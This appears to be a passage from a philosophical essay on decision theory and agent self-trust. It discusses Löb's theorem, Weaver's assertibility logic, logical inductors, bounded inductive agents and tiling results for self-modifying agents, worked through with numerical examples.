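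Adam's puzzle, which Isaacs and Levinstein don't discuss, is a good test of the rule. Suppose Adam is unsure of his own credences and thinks that exactly one of his options is irrational, with credence 0.7 that it is S1 (one box). S1 is then worth 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 80, and S2 (both boxes) is worth 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 50. By the ordinary rule, S2 is the irrational choice, although Adam can't tell. If he follows that rule, he takes S1 and gets $10. Conditional on his actual credences, however, S1 is worth 10 and S2 is worth 120, so if he follows the self-confident rule, he takes S2 and gets $120.

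He wins because Mr. Z. judges him by a rule he isn't using. If "irrational" instead means "contrary to the self-confident rule", the original circularity returns.

### Does a decision theory recommend itself?

An agent might also ask whether its decision theory is the best one to use. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) calls a theory *self-recommending* if it permits an agent who uses it to choose a decision theory to choose that same theory. In his test, an agent knows it will choose between two options, each with a fixed utility in each of two states, but doesn't know what the utilities will be. It values each decision theory by the utility of the options the theory would lead it to choose.

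Expected utility theory passes this test because no rival can beat it on average, however likely each problem is. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a patient is 40% confident of having Illness 1 and 60% confident of having Illness 2. Medicine 1 has a utility of 9 for Illness 1 and 3 for Illness 2, while Medicine 2 has utilities of 0 and 10. The expected utility is 5.4 for Medicine 1 and 6 for Medicine 2, so the theory selects Medicine 2. By the patient's own credences, a theory that selected Medicine 1 would do worse by 0.6. It could never make up the difference in another problem, because expected utility theory always selects an option with the highest expected utility.

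Many rivals to expected utility theory fail to recommend themselves. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets a cautious agent give less weight to the chance of a better outcome, for example by replacing a probability p with p². Such an agent values a fair coin toss for 3 units or nothing at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so it prefers 1 unit for certain. But Pettigrew calculates that, for its future choices, this agent would prefer a somewhat less cautious rule to its own. He also considers theories for agents with imprecise credences, which are represented by a set of credence functions instead of a single one. Most of these theories also fail to recommend themselves for at least some sets.

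Passing the test doesn't show that a theory is correct. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, passes easily. The agent might face a problem in which every option yields the lowest possible utility, so every theory has the same worst case, and Maximin permits choosing any of them, including itself.

Pettigrew argues that a decision theory is wrong if it tells an agent not to use it. If all its verdicts were correct, using it would be irrational, but using a theory whose verdicts are all correct can't be irrational. This argument is less convincing when someone rewards irrationality. The pill that made Adam forget the bonus was worth taking because it led him to choose irrationally, and Parfit's view allows that it can be rational to make oneself choose irrationally.

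Pettigrew's proof excludes such cases by assuming that the states are independent of the options, and he leaves causal and evidential decision theory for later work. The Adversarial Offer suggests that causal decision theory would fail a test that included these cases, because the buyer who pays on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale would prefer a rule that declined both boxes.

Neither self-confidence nor self-recommendation conflicts with the decision paradox. The self-confident rule doesn't tell an agent to believe that its choices are optimal. Pettigrew's result implies that expected utility theory selects an optimal option in every problem he considers, but all those problems have fixed payoffs. Adam's payoffs depend on which option is rational, so the result doesn't cover his problem.

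An agent can also recommend a rule in advance while expecting it to produce some mistakes. Suppose its calculations go wrong in one decision out of a hundred, each mistake loses it 50 units of utility, and checking would reduce its utility by 1 unit per decision. Mistakes lose it only 0.5 units per decision on average, so it should keep using its rule without checking. But it still has a 1% doubt about each choice, so it can't infer that an option is optimal just because it is choosing it.

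## How much can an agent trust its own reasoning without contradiction?

An agent that makes one mistake in a hundred has good reason not to trust each of its choices completely. Even an agent that acts only on proofs from true axioms, and so never reaches a false conclusion, can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P" only for claims that it can prove anyway. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that this is a problem for a machine that must rely on its own later reasoning or build a successor, and they called it the Löbian obstacle.

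### What a proof-based agent can't conclude

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that reasons in a formal system S and may take an action only after it has proved some sentence A, such as "this action is safe". It gets stuck in four situations:

- The machine builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable, but it can't infer A. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it knows how the check will turn out.
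- The machine finds a short proof that A is provable, but the proof of A itself is astronomically long.
- The machine proves that A(n) is provable for each number n, but it can't prove that A(n) is true for every n.
- The machine proves "either A is true or A is provable". Either should be enough for it to act, but it can't infer A.

Letting the machine act whenever it proves that A is provable solves the problems with the assistant and the long proof, but not the other two. No consistent system S of this kind can always infer "every A(n) is true" from "each A(n) is provable". Let A(n) be the statement "the number n does not encode a proof in S that 0 = 1". S can prove that each A(n) is provable, because if n doesn't encode such a proof, a finite check proves A(n), and if n does, S is inconsistent and proves everything. If S could then infer that every A(n) is true, it would prove its own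 consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

The obstacle also affects theories of belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem for an agent that draws the consequences of its beliefs, knows what it believes and believes every theorem of its own logic, if the language contains self-referential sentences. Standard logics of knowledge also assume that whatever the agent knows is true. This gives "if I know P, then P" for every P, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. Standard logics of belief assume only that the agent never believes a contradiction, but this amounts to "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by the same theorem the agent believes that 0 = 1. Most models of agency in game theory and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper concludes that these logics are unsuitable for agents that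 reason about themselves, and proposes two replacements.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's answer is to let the machine act on a sentence's being *assertible* instead of its being true or formally provable. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. With □A now meaning "A is assertible", the machine may infer □A from A, and □B from □A and □(A → B). It may also treat "A or B" as assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is.

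Weaver does not adopt the reverse inference, from □A to A, as a general principle, because that would mean accepting every justification as valid at once, including those that use the principle itself. He also gives up the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility, so the machine can't assume that a sentence is either assertible or not. Two justifications might depend on each other, and then nothing would settle whether either is valid.

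These omissions stop the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L is true, then L is assertible, but L denies this, so the machine can conclude that L is false. To reach a contradiction, it would also have to prove that L isn't assertible. It could do this with the principle "if L is assertible, then L", but it lacks that principle.

Weaver then adds an axiom stating that the system's other axioms are assertible. The enlarged system can prove that all its theorems, and even its own consistency, are assertible. He also gives the machine a new rule, under which □A permits any action that A would permit. The machine can now use its assistant's report, because whatever is provable is assertible. It can also act on "either A is true or A is provable", because □A follows in both cases. If each A(n) is provable, "A(n) is true for every n" is assertible, so the machine can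 act on that too.

The machine's designers still need reasons from outside the system to believe that the axioms of S are true. Weaver proves that if they are true, the enlarged system never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that such a sentence is assertible. Consistency of S isn't enough. If S consists of Peano arithmetic and the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the enlarged system proves that "0 = 1" is assertible. Every sentence follows from "0 = 1", so every sentence would be assertible, and the machine could take any action that some sentence permits.

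Weaver doesn't discuss offers like Mr. Z.'s, but his system applies to a simple one. Suppose Mr. Z. offers Adam the $100 bonus only for taking one box, which is enough for the paradox, and pays it if "taking one box is optimal" isn't assertible. One box yields $110 with the bonus and $10 without it, while both boxes yield $20. Taking one box is therefore optimal exactly when its optimality isn't assertible, a claim with the same form as L. Adam can prove that taking one box isn't optimal, but he can't prove that it would earn the bonus, so he takes both boxes. Gaifman also advises taking both boxes, but he restricts Adam's reasons rather than his logic.

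This keeps Adam's reasoning consistent but doesn't make the promise workable, because the system doesn't determine whether Mr. Z. should pay if Adam takes one box anyway. The system also doesn't help with the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which a₀ pays 1/2 and a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀. The program's output is an ordinary arithmetical fact, so excluded middle still applies to it, and a logically omniscient agent reaches the same contradiction as before.

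Building a successor that can act by itself is harder than using an assistant, because the machine must approve every judgement the successor might make. Weaver suggests letting the successor think but not act. If the successor must act, he gives each machine in the chain a number k and lets it take an action if it can prove that the action would make "the goal is achieved" assertible k times over (with □ repeated k times). Each machine's number is one less than its predecessor's, so each machine can approve the next.

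Ordinary whole numbers can't go down by one forever, so an endless chain requires "nonstandard" numbers, which the axioms allow but don't give definite values. Weaver suggests thinking of the first number in the chain as some unspecified, very large number. He doubts that the problem has a standard solution as currently posed, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions are broadly similar.

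### Logical inductors and the liar

An agent might do better with credences than with proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a program that estimates quantities from heuristic arguments. If the program learned that a good argument for a claim exists, it could become more confident of the claim without seeing the argument. It wouldn't need to be confident of the statement "if there is a good argument, the claim is true". The paper finds this kind of self-trust plausible because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply.

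In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) had already constructed a reasoner with a provable kind of self-trust. A logical inductor assigns credences to mathematical sentences and revises them every day, while a theorem prover slowly works out which sentences are true. Its credences act as prices. If its credence in a sentence is 0.7, traders can buy or sell a share for 70 cents, and the share pays $1 if the sentence is true. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Traders' orders must also vary continuously with prices, so they can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at an exact price.

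Suppose each day has its own sentence saying "on this day, the inductor's credence in this sentence is below 0.8". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's credence in these sentences approaches 0.8 over time. If the credence stayed around 0.7, the sentences would be true, and a trader could profit by buying shares at 70 cents. If it stayed around 0.9, they would be false, and a trader could profit by selling. The price must settle so near 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side of the threshold it will fall on.

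Unlike the liar sentence, each of these sentences is either true or false, and anyone who can calculate that day's credence precisely enough can determine which. A reflective oracle avoids a similar paradox by answering at random, but an inductor is a deterministic algorithm that can't predict such tiny differences in its own credences.

### The self-trust theorem

An inductor's credence in a sentence approximately equals the credence it expects to have later, but this isn't enough for it to trust its later credence. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in a claim might be certain that it will later reject the claim if it is true and accept it if it is false. Its expected later credence would also be 0.5, but it would be foolish to rely on its later opinion.

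A better definition of self-trust is

Cr_now(φ | Cr_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

An agent can't trust its later credences about every sentence. Such trust would mean that if the agent learned its later credence in φ would be above p, its credence in φ now would be at least p. Let φ be the sentence "my later credence in φ will be below 0.5". If the agent learns that its later credence in φ will be above 0.5, then φ is false and its credence in φ now should be 0, but trust requires at least 0.5.

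Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp condition "Cr_later(φ) > p" with a weight w between 0 and 1. The weight is 0 if the later credence is at most p and 1 if it is at least p + δ, and it rises steadily in between. Their self-trust theorem is

E_now(1(φ) · w) ≳ p · E_now(w),

where E_now is the inductor's current expectation and 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise. The sign ≳ means "at least as great, apart from an error that vanishes in the long run". The theorem holds for any efficiently computable series of sentences, and δ can be as small as one likes as long as it is positive.

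The paradoxical sentence φ shows why the softened threshold matters. The inductor's current credence in φ is about 0.5, so it assigns a probability of about 0.5 to its later credence being just above 0.5. Let p be 0.5. With a sharp threshold, w is 1 whenever the later credence is above 0.5, but φ is false in all those cases. The left side is then 0 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the inequality fails.

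Let δ be 0.01, and suppose the later credence never exceeds 0.5 by more than 0.0001. Then w is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, and the right side is at most 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025. As the later credence gets closer to the threshold, the right side shrinks towards 0, and the inequality holds in the limit.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the sharp version would be undesirable as well as false. An agent that knows its exact later credence in φ knows something its later self didn't take into account, so it shouldn't defer to that credence. It doesn't have this advantage if it knows the later credence only approximately. The inductor can therefore trust its later opinions in general and still disagree with them about a paradoxical sentence.

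A logical inductor's trust in its axioms is also limited. For any computable bound on proof length, an inductor that uses Peano arithmetic comes to believe that no proof within that bound leads to a contradiction. But its credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent never approaches 1, however long it runs.

### What happens when an inductor makes choices

A logical inductor only forms beliefs, so suppose an agent uses one to calculate each option's expected utility and always takes the option with the higher value, choosing a₁ if they tie. Garrabrant and colleagues don't discuss the offers below, but their theorem about paradoxical sentences applies to both.

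In a repeated Simplified Adversarial Offer, the agent's program chooses a₀ exactly when the agent's credence that it will do so is below 0.5. This makes "The program chooses a₀" a paradoxical sentence with a threshold of 0.5, and the agent's credence in it approaches 0.5. No contradiction arises, but the agent takes a₀ only about half the time. Its average reward is therefore about 0.25, half of what it would get by always taking a₀.

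The inductor can also handle a repeated version of Adam's offer. Suppose again that Mr. Z. offers the bonus only for taking one box, and pays it if the agent's own credences make taking both boxes look better. If the agent's credence that one box would earn the bonus is c, the expected value of taking one box is 10 + 100c dollars. This is less than the $20 from taking both exactly when c is below 0.1, so the sentence "one box would earn the bonus" is paradoxical with a threshold of 0.1, and c approaches 0.1 as the offer is repeated.

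The sentence is then true in about 10% of rounds. In those rounds, taking both boxes looks better, so the agent does so and gets $20. In the others, taking one box looks at least as good. If the agent breaks ties by taking one box, it gets $10 in each of these rounds, so it averages about $11 overall and never receives the bonus. Its credences are accurate, because one box would earn the bonus in about 10% of rounds, but it takes both boxes in exactly those rounds. These averages are approximate because Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the running frequency of true sentences keeps returning to values near the threshold.

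The agent has avoided contradiction in both offers, and each of its choices is optimal by its own credences. But this kind of self-trust is expensive, and it doesn't help on the factual reading, where no payment is consistent with Mr. Z.'s promise whatever the agent believes.

### Trusting promises that have passed tests

The inductor-based agent loses money because it compares what it takes with an estimate of what it leaves. The boundedly rational inductive agents in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* don't make this comparison. They face a long series of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also considers a set of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward.

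The agent must meet two conditions. First, it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If eₜ is its estimate in round t and rₜ is its reward, then for every ε > 0, the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds must be at most ε for all sufficiently large T.

The second condition is that the agent must *cover* each hypothesis. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the promised reward is higher than the agent's own estimate. It may reject a hypothesis infinitely often only if it has tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the actual rewards have fallen short of the promised ones by a total that grows without limit.

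Either condition is easy to meet by itself. In the repeated Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent that always takes a₁ and estimates 0 never overestimates. An agent that always takes a₁ and estimates 1 never rejects a hypothesis, because no hypothesis can promise more. Both agents get nothing. But an agent that meets both conditions learns to take a₀:

1. Consider the hypothesis that always recommends a₀ and promises 1/2. Whenever the agent follows it, the reward is exactly 1/2, so the hypothesis never falls short.
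2. The agent can therefore reject this hypothesis only finitely often. In all but finitely many rounds, its own estimate must be at least 1/2.
3. Since it doesn't overestimate in the long run, its average reward must reach at least 1/2 in the limit.
4. Whenever it takes a₁, it gets 0. It can average 1/2 only if the share of rounds in which it takes a₀ approaches 100%.

The agent may still take a₁ occasionally. If a hypothesis recommends a₁ and predicts a reward of 1, an agent that estimates 1/2 must keep testing it. It could run these tests in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a million rounds it would have run 20 tests and lost the 1/2 available from a₀ in each, for an average loss of 0.00001 per round.

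Such an agent trusts a promise of reward to the extent that the promise has survived testing. It doesn't assume that each of its choices is optimal, and some of the choices it makes to test promises clearly aren't.

The same proof works for a repeated version of Adam's offer, which the paper doesn't consider. The agent has an estimate only for the option it takes, so Mr. Z. needs a definition of "irrational" that fits such an agent. Suppose he calls the agent irrational, and pays the bonus for taking one box, if its estimate is below the $20 it could certainly get from both. The hypothesis "take both boxes and expect $20" is always right about the payoff, so the agent's estimate is at least $20 in all but finitely many rounds. In those rounds, taking one box earns no bonus and pays only $10. To average $20, the agent must learn to take both boxes almost every time. That average is much higher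 than the $11 it would get by maximising with an inductor's credences.

These results hold only in the limit, so they give no guidance on what Adam should do when he first meets Mr. Z. The agent also needs more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. If it covers every hypothesis that a computer can evaluate within some time limit, the agent itself can't run within that limit, except in trivial cases. It can learn which simpler programs to trust, but it can't test a hypothesis as complex as itself in the same way.

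### When an agent endorses its successor

An agent that could rewrite itself has to decide whether to leave its later decisions alone. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties trusts its later selves. An agent that follows causal decision theory doesn't trust its later self in Newcomb's problem, because before the prediction it would prefer to turn itself into an agent that takes one box.

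Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, paying just loses it $10. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so the updateless agent pays.

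An agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every choice, so the agent has no later reasoning to trust. A realistic agent would have to trust later decisions that it can't predict in detail.

They therefore turn to a version that chooses its response to each observation separately, but this agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and doesn't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability r to its other choice being red, the expected payoff in dollars is 5r for red and 10(1 − r) for green. It therefore presses red if r is above 2/3, and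 doing so both times earns it $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have a good reason to modify itself.

One of their proofs simply assumes that the agent avoids such traps. They criticise this as "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". Their main theorem uses more specific assumptions:

- A modification changes only one of the agent's responses and can't force further modifications.
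- Modifying itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as pretending to do so and then making the same later choice anyway.
- The agent is certain that the choices it makes separately will fit together well.
- The agent is certain that whatever it chooses will maximise its expected utility.
- The agent expects at least as much from "whichever later option is best" as from the best option it could name.

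Given these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The self-trust assumption, that the agent is certain it will maximise expected utility, is harmless here because the assumption about pretending rules out offers like Mr. Z.'s. If Adam takes the pill that makes him forget the bonus, he takes one box on impulse and gets $110. If he only pretends to take the pill and then takes one box because he wants the bonus, he gets $10. Modifying himself is worth more than pretending to, so the theorem doesn't apply, and Adam has a reason to want a less rational successor. Offers that depend on a prediction can still satisfy the assumption about pretending if the predictor responds only to what the agent does.

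The weakest part of the theorem is the assumption about "whichever later option is best". Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent underestimate its later choice by an amount ε. Modifying itself can then look better than leaving itself alone, but by no more than ε. For the agent to trust its successors fully, ε would have to shrink to 0 for all possible modifications together as the agent learned. The follow-up doesn't show that this will happen.

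Demski and colleagues hope that logical induction can help supply the missing account of learning. But an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so the agent's commitments would be arbitrary. They propose further coherence conditions to deal with this. However, they describe their existing theorems as "mathematical sketches" and offer only a conjecture about agents that are still working out what follows from their beliefs.
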